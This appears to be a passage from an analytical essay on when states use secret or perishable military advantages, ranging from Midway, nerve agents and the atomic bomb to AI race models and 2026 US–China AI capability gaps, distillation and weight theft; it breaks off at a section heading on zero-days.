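### Acting on broken codes

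A state that reads an enemy's messages must decide each time whether to act on what it learns, because acting may reveal that it has broken the code. In May 1942 US Navy codebreakers learned that Japan was about to attack a place its messages called "AF". They suspected Midway Island. Armed Forces Journal describes how they told the garrison there, by undersea cable, to send an uncoded radio message saying that its water distillation plant had broken down. Soon afterwards a Japanese message reported that "AF" was short of fresh water. The American fleet went to Midway and won one of the most important battles of the Pacific War.

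The threshold model recommends this sort of use, in which a state saves a perishable advantage for a moment when a great deal is at stake. The navy risked alerting Japan for the chance to surprise its main carrier force.

The bombing of Coventry in November 1940 is poor evidence of restraint, although it is the usual example. Armed Forces Journal says that Churchill declined to order special defences against a large raid that decrypted German messages had revealed, and so avoided arousing German suspicion. It adds that nobody knows whether the messages named the city. Many historians think Churchill expected the bombers to attack London, in which case he did not sacrifice Coventry to protect the secret.

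### German nerve agents

In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist looking for new insecticides, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. It blocks an enzyme that muscles need to relax, so a victim soon cannot breathe. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun during the Second World War and put much of it into bombs and shells. The Allies had nothing like it and did not understand what Germany had until they captured some of the shells in April 1945. For about three years Germany had a large secret lead in a weapon that was ready to use.

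German leaders seem not to have known that they were ahead. On a widely repeated account, Hitler asked Otto Ambros, a chemist at the company that made tabun, in May 1943 whether the Allies had nerve agents too. Ambros said they probably did, because chemists had published work on related compounds decades earlier and American journals had recently stopped covering the subject. Flerov had interpreted a similar silence about uranium correctly in 1942, but Ambros was wrong. The Americans had not discovered nerve agents and were apparently withholding research on insecticides, including DDT.

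It is hard to say how much this mistake mattered. The Allies had huge stocks of older gases, and by 1944 they controlled the air over Germany, so they could have retaliated against German cities even without tabun. The German army depended on horses, which are difficult to protect from gas. At the Nuremberg trials Albert Speer testified that some leaders, including Joseph Goebbels, wanted to use gas late in the war. Germany still held back, although by then it was losing badly and had little time left to use any weapon.

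### The atomic bomb in 1945

The atomic bomb is the closest example of the secret lead the argument describes, because almost nobody outside the project knew about it and the United States used it three weeks after the first test. The United States tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. On 6 August it dropped a uranium bomb of a different, untested design on Hiroshima, and three days later it dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

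Little evidence suggests that American leaders hurried because they thought another country was about to catch up. Germany had surrendered, and General Groves expected the Soviet Union to need many years. They hurried mainly because the war with Japan was killing large numbers of people every week. American forces were due to invade Japan in November. The Soviet Union had promised to attack Japan in August, and some historians think President Truman's advisers wanted the war to end before Soviet armies could claim much of East Asia.

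Some officials also valued the bomb for its effect on Moscow. In May 1945, Leó Szilárd, the physicist who had urged Roosevelt to act in 1939, met James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. By Szilárd's account, Byrnes thought that showing the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in Europe. Hoping to benefit from a lead is different from fearing its loss. Historians disagree about how much such hopes mattered, though most agree that the wish to end the war was enough to explain the decision to use the bomb.

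The scientists who argued for restraint worried most about the lead running out. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck sent the government the Franck Report. It said that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because Soviet physicists knew enough to repeat the work. The United States would then be less safe, since its people and industry were crowded into large cities. The report argued that only an international agreement could prevent this, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required. The committee proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of observers from many countries.

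It also argued that, if no agreement was likely, the United States might gain more by keeping the bomb hidden than by using the first few inefficient bombs against Japan. If the bomb stayed secret, other countries would join a race slowly because they wouldn't know that such a bomb would work.

A month later Szilárd gathered 70 signatures for a petition to Truman. The signers asked that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that Truman make the decision himself, according to *Are you really in a race?* They warned that if rival powers had these weapons without any control, cities everywhere would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

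A panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, had already rejected the Franck committee's main proposal, a demonstration of the bomb, because they could think of none likely to end the war. The bomb might fail in front of the observers, and Japan's leaders might not be impressed by an explosion in a desert. The panel did not have to show that the lead would last, because the question was how Japan would respond.

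The scientists were right that the lead would be short. Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. But restraint may not have slowed him down much. Soviet spies had been inside the Manhattan Project for years, so the secret that the Franck committee wanted to protect was already partly lost.

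### The American monopoly and preventive war

After Hiroshima, the American nuclear lead was no longer a secret, although the size of the stockpile remained secret. The monopoly is still a useful test of the preventive motive, because everybody knew it would end. A state should feel that motive more strongly when it expects to lose a great advantage than at almost any other time.

Secrecy led American planners to overestimate their own country's lead. When they drew up the first plans for a war with the Soviet Union, they had no reliable figures for the US atomic stockpile. They assumed they would have many bombs at once, but there were nine, according to *The Early War Plans* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

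Some officers and officials argued for attacking first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) finds the idea in several official papers, though its supporters often put it cryptically because Americans disliked the idea of striking first. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, held that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force meant to destroy the United States, so destroying that force before the enemy could use it would count as defence. In January 1947 General Albert Wedemeyer warned that the Soviets would have atomic weapons within a few years and could launch a devastating surprise attack.

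The proposal to strike first reached President Truman. In 1947, a board that had studied atomic tests in the Pacific recommended that the United States redefine aggression and be ready to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed these passages so that Truman would consider them carefully, and told him that the decision was political and his to make. The defence secretary, James Forrestal, explained that the change would make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

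Much of this was closer to pre-emption than to preventive war, since the board had in mind an enemy preparing to strike. Anderson's definition was broader and would have justified an attack on almost any hostile country building long-range bombers.

Truman did not adopt the policy. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. Gentile warns that Truman's memoirs apply the later idea of deterrence to years when American plans were for winning a war, so they are better evidence of what Truman decided than of how people around him thought. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, spoke publicly of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

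The United States also had military reasons to hold back. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the Soviet people's will to fight, and might even unite them. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. Fearon's condition for preventive war assumed that victory would settle the dispute for good, which the Harmon Report gave little reason to expect.

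The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 came years before the date the CIA thought most likely, and it made the end of the American advantage a practical problem. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called his study of the following five years "A Wasting Asset". The central document in the debate over how to respond was NSC-68, a policy paper officials wrote for Truman in April 1950. The National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68* estimates that within four years a Soviet surprise attack could seriously damage vital centres of the United States. The paper listed war as one of four possible courses, alongside isolation, no change, and a rapid build-up of Western strength. It recommended the build-up and rejected an American surprise attack, partly because atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union give in.

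The build-up was meant for more than defense. Trachtenberg (1999) points out in *Making Grand Strategy* that NSC-68 aimed to push back Soviet power by building a military advantage so large that Moscow would retreat without a fight. The United States never carried this out. It decided on major rearmament in late 1950, but the military balance took two years to change, and by then Truman's administration was about to leave office. Eisenhower's administration cut military spending and had settled for a defensive strategy by the end of 1954.

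In 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that an arms race might one day force the United States to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. The following year, his administration ruled out preventive war in a basic policy paper.

American leaders never had a time when both the means and the moment seemed right for attacking the Soviet Union. In the first years they had few bombs and no defence of Western Europe. By the time they had several hundred bombs, the Soviet Union had begun to build its own. A state can lose its advantage while it is still trying to make it usable, and during that time the natural response is to build faster rather than attack.

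Scholars disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war. *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses a later book by Trachtenberg, who had come to think the impulse towards it was much stronger than most scholars realised. Betts praised him for admitting that the evidence had changed his mind, but thought him a little too sympathetic to the idea and too ready to blur preventive war with pre-emption. Other reviewers doubted whether enough documents were available to support confident conclusions.

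Paul Nitze, NSC-68's main author, later argued that people who called one-sided nuclear advantages dangerous were forgetting that the United States had once had an "absolute monopoly" (quoted in *Preponderance Lost*). His argument has some force, since no nuclear war followed. But it rests on a single case, and Nitze himself had wanted to take greater risks of war than Truman or Eisenhower would accept.

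### First use in Ukraine

Leaders can hold wrong beliefs about a new weapon for years because nothing tests those beliefs until a war. Tracy's study compares what officials and analysts said about four Russian weapons before and after their first use in combat, in Ukraine.

The Kinzhal was the most famous. President Putin announced this air-launched missile in 2018 and called it hypersonic, meaning faster than five times the speed of sound. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told senators in 2020 that there was "no defense against hypersonic" weapons. Russia first fired Kinzhals at Ukraine in March 2022, at supply depots that ordinary missiles could also have hit. In May 2023 Ukraine shot one down with an American Patriot system, using a type of interceptor that had entered service in the late 1990s. By late 2024 Ukraine had reportedly stopped about a quarter of the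 Kinzhals it tried to intercept, and slightly more than a third of the Tsirkons, another hypersonic missile.

By contrast, some analysts underrated Russia's glide bombs, which are old unguided bombs fitted with wings and satellite guidance so that they can glide about 70 kilometres. When the bombs appeared in early 2023, these analysts took them as evidence that Russia was running out of better weapons. The bombs turned out to be cheap, very hard to shoot down, and important to Russia's advances. Russia ordered more than 70,000 of the wing and guidance kits for 2025, and NATO held a competition to find a defence.

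The fourth weapon, the Oreshnik ballistic missile, surprised people in November 2024. Ukrainian officials at first thought it was an intercontinental missile. Within days, analysts were describing it as a new arrangement of old technology and saying it had done limited damage at great expense.

Tracy found that in each case people soon came to see the weapon as fairly ordinary. He calls this normalisation through use, and suggests that it may lower the risk of escalation because it makes the owner less overconfident and its enemies less anxious. If he is right, overrating a new weapon is most dangerous before anyone has used it.

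People can also explain away evidence against a belief. After the first interceptions, many commentators decided that the Kinzhal had never been a true hypersonic weapon, and kept expecting great things of the Tsirkon until Ukraine reported shooting that down too. Tracy also worked mainly from statements by Russia's adversaries, which are weak evidence of whether Russian leaders became less confident. Those leaders had publicised both missiles long before using them. The correction would probably be weaker for a truly secret weapon, especially something like a network break-in, where outsiders may never learn what it was supposed to do or whether it worked.

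Using an untested weapon on a small scale is one of the few ways a state can learn how effective it is, as Haig's defenders say of the Somme. But doing so also gives the enemy that information.

### The choice of cases

These cases are not a fair sample of secret weapons. States seldom disclose a secret capability that they let expire unused, so historians probably miss many cases of restraint. People also judge early use by its result. If Haig's tanks had broken through on the Somme, few people would now call the attack premature. Almost all the cases involve Britain, Germany or the United States, and only the American monopoly tests whether a fading lead makes a state start a war in peacetime. Counting the uses and non-uses here would therefore not give a reliable rate of use.

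The cases are more useful for showing how leaders reasoned. The argument for using a secret weapon early is that the advantage ends once a rival copies it. But a rival that copied gas or foil could also use it in return, and those who expected this argued for waiting. That reason for waiting does not apply to software flaws, because a rival gains no weapon by repairing one. Fear that the secret would soon expire was not the main known reason for using a weapon in any of the cases in the table.

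| Weapon | Lead its owner believed it had | Pressure for early use | How ready it was | What the owner did | Rival's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine, 1915 | Months, from a stronger chemical industry | Falkenhayn wanted a trial and a diversion | Gas ready, no reserves | Used it for a local gain | Simple masks in days, own gas in five months |
| Tanks, 1916 | Britain knew of no German tank | A stalled offensive | 49 unreliable machines | Used them for a local gain | Better bullets and guns within months, own tanks in 18 months |
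| Radar-jamming foil, 1942–43 | Each side thought it alone had it | Bomber losses | Ready | Both held back until Britain used it in July 1943 | New tactics at once, new radar in months |
| German nerve agents, 1942–45 | Probably none, though the real lead was large | Some Nazi leaders, late in the war | Large stocks ready | Never used them | None before the war ended |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | From a few years to about twenty | The war with Japan | One design tested, very few bombs | Used two | Soviet test in four years |
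| US nuclear advantage, 1945–54 | Large but certain to shrink | Some officers and officials | Nine bombs early on, hundreds later | Considered preventive war and rejected it | Soviet test in 1949, then a growing arsenal |

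## How haste and secrecy make a new capability less safe

Haig's tanks broke down on the Somme partly because he used them before engineers had found their faults. A state in a hurry shortens testing and training, and may send a weapon into service before anyone has written down what to do when it goes wrong. Secrecy can make a weapon less safe even without haste, because few people can look for faults and the eventual users may not be able to practise.

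Extra time fixes the problems that haste causes, but it may do little about those that come from secrecy. Suppose Arden tests its system on copies of Brevia's networks that leave out a link between the air-defence command and a civilian airport. Another six months of trials on the same copies wouldn't reveal the missing link. An air traffic engineer might think of it straight away, but she isn't one of the two hundred people who know the system exists.

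Software is especially hard to test away from the place where it will run. In February 2007 a group of American F-22 fighters lost their navigation systems when they crossed the International Date Line on the way to Japan, and had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Engineers fixed the fault within 48 hours. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* points out that the failure would have been much more serious in bad weather or combat. A missile defence has to work in the first few minutes it is needed, which leaves no time for a software update.

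*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that research on military accidents has concentrated on how armed forces use software after they field it and has neglected the development stage, when developers make critical safety decisions. Safety depends heavily on whether the software's future operators can comment throughout development or only in the final tests. Developers may have no operators to consult before those tests if the programme is secret, and they may not wait for operators' answers if it is rushed.

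### The French mitrailleuse

The French mitrailleuse of 1870 shows what secrecy can do without haste. It was an early rapid-fire gun with 25 rifle barrels on an artillery carriage. A good crew could fire about 100 rounds a minute. France began making it in 1865. The army tested it thoroughly in 1868, hiding the guns in tents for fear of spies, and the mechanism worked very well. About 190 guns were ready when war with Prussia broke out in July 1870.

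The gun was mostly a disappointment. According to Armed Forces Journal, it was best suited to supporting infantry, but the French gave it to artillery units because it looked like a cannon. The gunners, who were used to a very different kind of weapon, fired the new gun from much too far away. The French then blamed the gun, which probably contributed to their long resistance to machine guns.

The gunners were largely doing what the designer wanted, so this account blames them too much. Auguste Verchère de Reffye, the officer in charge of the project, meant the mitrailleuse to fire at ranges of 1,000 to 2,500 metres, beyond the reach of rifles. At that distance, crews usually couldn't see where their bullets landed, so they couldn't correct their aim. The bullets also flew so close together that several often hit the same man.

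The main fault of the French mitrailleuse was in the plan for using it, which trials of the mechanism could not reveal. Because of the secrecy, few infantry officers knew enough about the gun to question the plan, and some crews were so inexperienced that they damaged the firing mechanism. The gun could work. At the Battle of Gravelotte, a battery that found the range quickly did terrible harm to massed Prussian infantry. But better tactics would probably not have changed the war, since the French had fewer than 200 mitrailleuses in battle at any time, compared with about 100,000 modern rifles.

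The American F-117 was also secret, but the people planning the 1991 air campaign against Iraq learned about it in time to work out how to use it. They first intended to send several of the aircraft against each target, as they would with ordinary bombers. They later realised that one F-117 could attack up to two targets with little or no support, so they spread the force across Iraq. Armed Forces Journal credits the change to both their knowledge of the aircraft and the time they had to think about it.

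### A race in which safety costs speed

How much safety a state gives up also depends on what it thinks its rivals can do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model also fits any other race with a large prize for finishing first.

Each team has a fixed capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so the chance of disaster is 1 − s and depends only on the winner's precautions.

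A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Arden and Brevia are the only teams, µ is 2 and e is 1. Arden's capability is 1.5 and Brevia's is 1.2. The outcome depends on who knows these numbers.

- **Neither state knows any capability, even its own.** Both take every precaution, and the chance of disaster is zero. If Arden cut its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 55 per cent. But it would succeed in only nine wins out of ten, so its overall chance of success would fall to just over 49 per cent.
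- **Each state knows only its own capability.** Each sets its safety level at half its capability, so Arden chooses 0.75 and Brevia 0.6. Arden wins by 0.75 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. A weaker team takes fewer precautions because it would probably lose if it took more.
- **Both states know both capabilities.** Arden sets its safety level at 0.3, the size of its lead. Brevia could match Arden's score of 1.2 only by taking no precautions at all, which would make a disaster certain. If Arden chose 0.5 instead, Brevia could win with a safety level of 0.19, and would prefer that small chance of success to losing. So Arden stays at 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

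The general rules are:

- No information: s = µ / (en)
- Private information: s = x / (en − e + 1)
- Public information: s = Δ / e

Here n is the number of teams, x is a team's own capability, and Δ is the gap between the best team and the next best. The public rule gives the best team's safety level. In all three cases, s is at most 1.

The next table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

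| µ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowing more about a rival can therefore make a disaster more likely. When capabilities are private, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, which means its rival must be weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are very capable. Two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, at least when µ is large. If µ is 10 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is about 1 per cent with private information and 10 per cent with public.

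The last row of the table is an exception. When µ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by cutting corners. If enmity is also fairly low, public information is safer than private information.

Public information also helps if it reveals a wide gap in capability. If Brevia's capability were only 0.3 and both sides knew it, Arden could take every precaution and still win. With private information, Arden would still choose a precaution level of 0.75, because it would have to guard against the possibility that Brevia was stronger.

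On this model, Arden might make a disaster less likely by hiding how good its laboratory is. That is an argument for secrecy, but it considers only one of secrecy's effects. The model assumes that a team can reach any level of safety it likes without outside help, and the mitrailleuse suggests that a secret programme can't always do that.

### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of their model but let a weaker state win by luck. How much luck matters depends on a number they call decisiveness, m. State 1 wins with probability

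e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. Take Arden's score of 0.75 and Brevia's of 0.6. Arden's chance of winning is 54 per cent if m is 1, 68 per cent if m is 5 and 95 per cent if m is 20.

In both models, states take fewer precautions when they are more hostile to each other. In both, a race is never more dangerous when neither side knows any capabilities than when each knows only its own, and with private information a more capable state takes at least as much care as a weaker one. When m is extremely large, luck plays no role, and under public information the later model gives the same choices as the earlier one.

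Models of technology races differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information was more dangerous than private information only when m, which is higher when luck matters less, was above about 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a state's chance of winning, so two evenly matched states have less reason to do it. The remaining danger comes mostly from states that take risks because they suspect they are behind. Public information can reduce this danger by reassuring some of them or showing them that they have no real chance of winning.

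Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical examples that are only loosely related to their model. They cite the missile gap, but the American rush to build missiles isn't evidence that the Americans neglected safety. They also cite South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race, but its neighbours had no nuclear weapons programmes to accelerate.

The atomic bomb fits the model better. Early estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race became more decisive as this uncertainty shrank, and that the United States then took more risks. They point out that it went ahead with the 1945 test in New Mexico even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But Teller's colleagues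 had checked the danger and shown that it was very unlikely, so the test is at least as good an example of people taking care under pressure.

Both models also treat a race as a single choice. In reality, rivals can watch each other and slow down together, though secrecy makes this harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a shared disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger is small, but if it is large enough, they can hold back without any outside authority because each will stay slow as long as the other does.

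Hidden work makes this restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can work in private for six months before its rival sees any result, it can break the arrangement and gain a six-month lead before the rival responds. A longer delay makes breaking the arrangement more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Secrecy might therefore make a single desperate race safer but also make it harder for the rivals to avoid racing.

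### Why a state that feels far ahead may take more care

These models raise a problem for the argument about secret leads. If Arden believes it is far ahead, it should feel able to slow down and test its system properly, but the argument predicts that it will be careless.

The model from Armstrong and colleagues can be used to show how a false belief affects safety, although they don't study this case. Suppose Arden's capability is 1.5 and Brevia's is 1.2, but Brevia hides so much that Arden thinks Brevia's capability is only 0.3. Arden takes every precaution and gets a score of 0.5. If Brevia knows this, it can beat Arden with a safety level just under 0.7. Arden's mistake then lowers the chance of disaster to about 30 per cent, from 70 per cent if both states had known the truth.

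Some experimental evidence supports the idea that those ahead in a race take more care. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a participant forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate reward, but it raised the chance of a setback if that participant won or tied. Participants who were ahead tended to choose it less often, and those who were behind chose it more often.

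The evidence is weak, however. The experiment did not support the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance about the level of risk and the participants' attitudes to it. They found the effect of being ahead in a later, exploratory analysis, and its statistical significance depended on whether they accounted for each participant's first choice. The more reliable finding was that people took risks after their opponents did. The participants also put only themselves at risk, whereas an accident with Arden's system could hurt other people.

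A leader may also use its advantage to finish the race instead of making the race safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race to build an AI far more capable than people, suggests that a confident front-runner might race if it knows exactly what it needs to win. Governments in the model can only pause completely or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so a leader that could slow down slightly might behave differently.

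Safety also depends on how the rival behaves. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap makes a race more dangerous when the two sides are bitter enemies. So even if Arden becomes more careful as its lead grows, Brevia may become less careful.

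Whether confidence makes Arden itself careless depends partly on how long it expects its lead to last. Suppose its system has a 40 per cent chance of causing a serious accident if Arden uses it today, and every three months of testing halves that chance. Using the system brings a gain of 100, and an accident causes a loss of 200. The next table compares a lead with a 90 per cent chance of lasting through each three-month period and one with a 50 per cent chance.

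| Testing before use | Chance of an accident | Value if the lead is durable (90%) | Value if the lead is fragile (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| 3 months | 20% | 54 | **30** |
| 6 months | 10% | 65 | 20 |
| 9 months | 5% | **66** | 11 |
| 12 months | 2.5% | 62 | 6 |

Arden should test for nine months if its lead is durable, but for only three if the lead is fragile, even though the shorter testing period quadruples the risk of an accident. If ministers wrongly believe the lead is fragile, they will take that extra risk unnecessarily.

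Now suppose they also think that using the system would bring a gain of 200. They would still test for six months if their lead were durable, but with a fragile lead they would use the system immediately and face a 40 per cent chance of an accident. As in the threshold model, overrating the system causes real haste only when the lead also seems short.

Ministers can also be careless because they underrate the system's faults. If they think today's chance of an accident is 10 per cent when it is really 40, they will test for only three months even with a durable lead. They will then expect a 5 per cent chance of an accident, when the real chance is 20 per cent. Secrecy makes this mistake more likely because most of the people who can judge a secret system helped to build it.

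### Superiority does not prevent accidents

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues in the CNAS report *Technology Roulette* that a country can have the best weapons in the world and still not be secure. One strong reason to seek superiority is that it deters enemies from attacking. But it can't deter accidents, because nobody decides to cause them. Arden's strength might persuade Brevia not to attack, but it wouldn't stop Arden's own code from spreading further than intended, as Stuxnet did.

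Danzig thinks the pursuit of superiority makes accidents more likely. It brings more complex and unfamiliar systems into service, and these interact in ways their makers didn't plan. Rivals copy them, perhaps with lower standards and less money for safety. He also doubts that keeping a person involved in each operation helps much, and expects it to help less over time. Once a country depends on a system, making it safe can be extremely expensive or even impossible, so it is best done during design.

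The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how secrecy can add to the harm an accident causes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to Ken Alibek, later a senior official in the programme, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

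Danzig's argument doesn't show that superiority always makes a country less safe. A state with a long lead has time for better tests, as the race models suggest, and a state far behind may have to take risks to catch up. Nobody can reliably estimate the risk of accidents, so it is hard to know how much superiority is worth giving up to reduce that risk. But CNAS is right to treat accidents as a separate problem. Arden's lead gives it time to make its system safer, but its ministers could easily spend that time making the system more powerful instead.

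### What delay costs

Waiting can also do harm. While Britain held back its radar-jamming foil, German defences went on killing bomber crews that the foil might have protected. A state at war may be right to use a weapon that it would still be testing in peacetime.

To include the loss from waiting in the testing example, suppose Arden is at war, its lead is durable, and it loses 20 for every three months it waits. Nine months of testing is now worth only 6, while three months, the best option, is worth 34. Arden should accept a 20 per cent chance of an accident, even though it knows that more testing would reduce that chance.

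Delay can be even more harmful for a defender. Suppose Arden's system finds a flaw in the software that runs Arden's own power stations, and engineers write a repair. If they install it without testing, there is a 5 per cent chance of a failure that does damage worth 10. A week of testing would lower that chance to 1 per cent, which reduces the expected damage by 0.4. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that an attacker will use the flaw during that week and do damage worth 100, waiting adds 10 to the expected damage. The engineers should install the repair at once unless the chance of an attack that week is below 0.4 per cent.

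Neither reply does much to justify Arden's plan to break into Brevia's air defences. The two states are at peace, so delaying the attack causes no deaths. Arden can use the system to repair its own networks without using it against Brevia's. By testing the attack for longer, Arden would mainly lose some of its lead, and its ministers may be wrong about how quickly that lead is shrinking.

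## Secret and perishable AI capabilities in 2026

Arden's system has a real counterpart. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic claims that Mythos can do this in every major operating system and web browser, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and at first gave only about 40 organisations access. Two people quoted in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) said that Mythos was being used by the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and carries out cyberattacks for the United States.

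Rivals know that Mythos exists and roughly what it can do, so it is not itself a secret lead. But they don't know which flaws it has found or what the NSA has built with it. Neither side knows what the other's developers have finished and not released.

### How far ahead American models are

Most published estimates put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. The Cipher Brief reports that open Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best American models by three to six months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of that size when it released V4. The research organisation Epoch AI has put the gap at about four months for open models and about seven in a broader estimate. The UK AI Security Institute has put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart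 it* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says that people inside the Trump administration believe the American lead is roughly six months. It adds that China is probably years behind in making advanced chips.

The officials' figure lies within the range of the others, so there is no sign that secrecy has made them exaggerate the lead. But these comparisons depend largely on released models. Suppose the best released American model is six months ahead of the best released Chinese one. If American developers have made another two months of progress in private and Chinese developers another five, the real gap is three months. If those two figures are reversed, the gap is nine months. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, makes the same point about China's unreleased models and says the true gap could be smaller or larger than the public one. American developers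 also hold models back, as Mythos shows.

The gap also depends on what one measures. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites the Arena leaderboard, on which the American lead fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. Arena ranks models largely by which answers people prefer, which is weak evidence of who could break into an air-defence network. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that tests of AI's abilities are often imprecise or wrong. Two governments could therefore each conclude from the same evidence that it was ahead.

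### A lead in models and a lead in forces

The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless for military purposes because armed forces take years to absorb AI, but that doesn't quite follow. If Arden gets a model in January, Brevia gets an equal one in July and both need two years to field it, Arden's forces will still have it six months earlier. Arden loses this advantage only if Brevia fields its model faster. If Brevia needs 15 months, its forces will have the model three months before Arden's.

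To rely on a model in battle, a military needs good data, secure computers, clear rules about who may act on the results, and connections to equipment designed decades ago. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck trying to meet these requirements. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or the equipment troops carry, and an enemy would try to cut the connection early in a war. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works without a cloud connection, but the project is at an early stage.

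A Pentagon official told The New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. This mostly shows how fast the Pentagon can get access to a model, and commanders still have to learn when to trust it. Scharre (2026), writing about the American war with Iran, argues that the United States will not have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons, because drones and AI are already spreading to smaller states and armed groups.

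Breaking into networks is partly an exception. A model can do much of that work over an ordinary connection, with no new aircraft or radios, so a lead in models becomes a military lead much faster. If a state hurries to use a six-month AI lead, it will most likely do so in cyber operations.

### Copying and theft

Rivals can catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They send the stronger model, called the teacher, a huge number of questions and collect its answers and any reasoning it shows. They then adjust their own model, the student, until it gives similar answers. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so a company can lose much of its advantage through its own product even if its computers are perfectly secure.

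Elbaum's example is a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers trained a student model for $600. He compares this with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's model Llama. The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it was, because the researchers started from Llama and the $600 covered only its further training on answers from an OpenAI model.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, in a memo quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Elbaum calls distillation a major driver of the narrowing gap. He may be right, but the leaderboard shows only that the gap narrowed, not why. It may also have narrowed because Chinese developers do their own research and the United States has loosened some of its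 controls on selling them chips.

Secrecy is a good defence against distillation, which involves training a student model on another model's answers. Arden's system would be safe from it as long as outsiders couldn't use the system. A company that sells access to its model loses this protection, though it keeps some if it limits access to a few dozen customers. The greater danger for a secret model is that someone steals the weights. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model, so China's shortage of advanced chips would limit how widely it could use a stolen one.

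### How AI shortens the life of a zero-day

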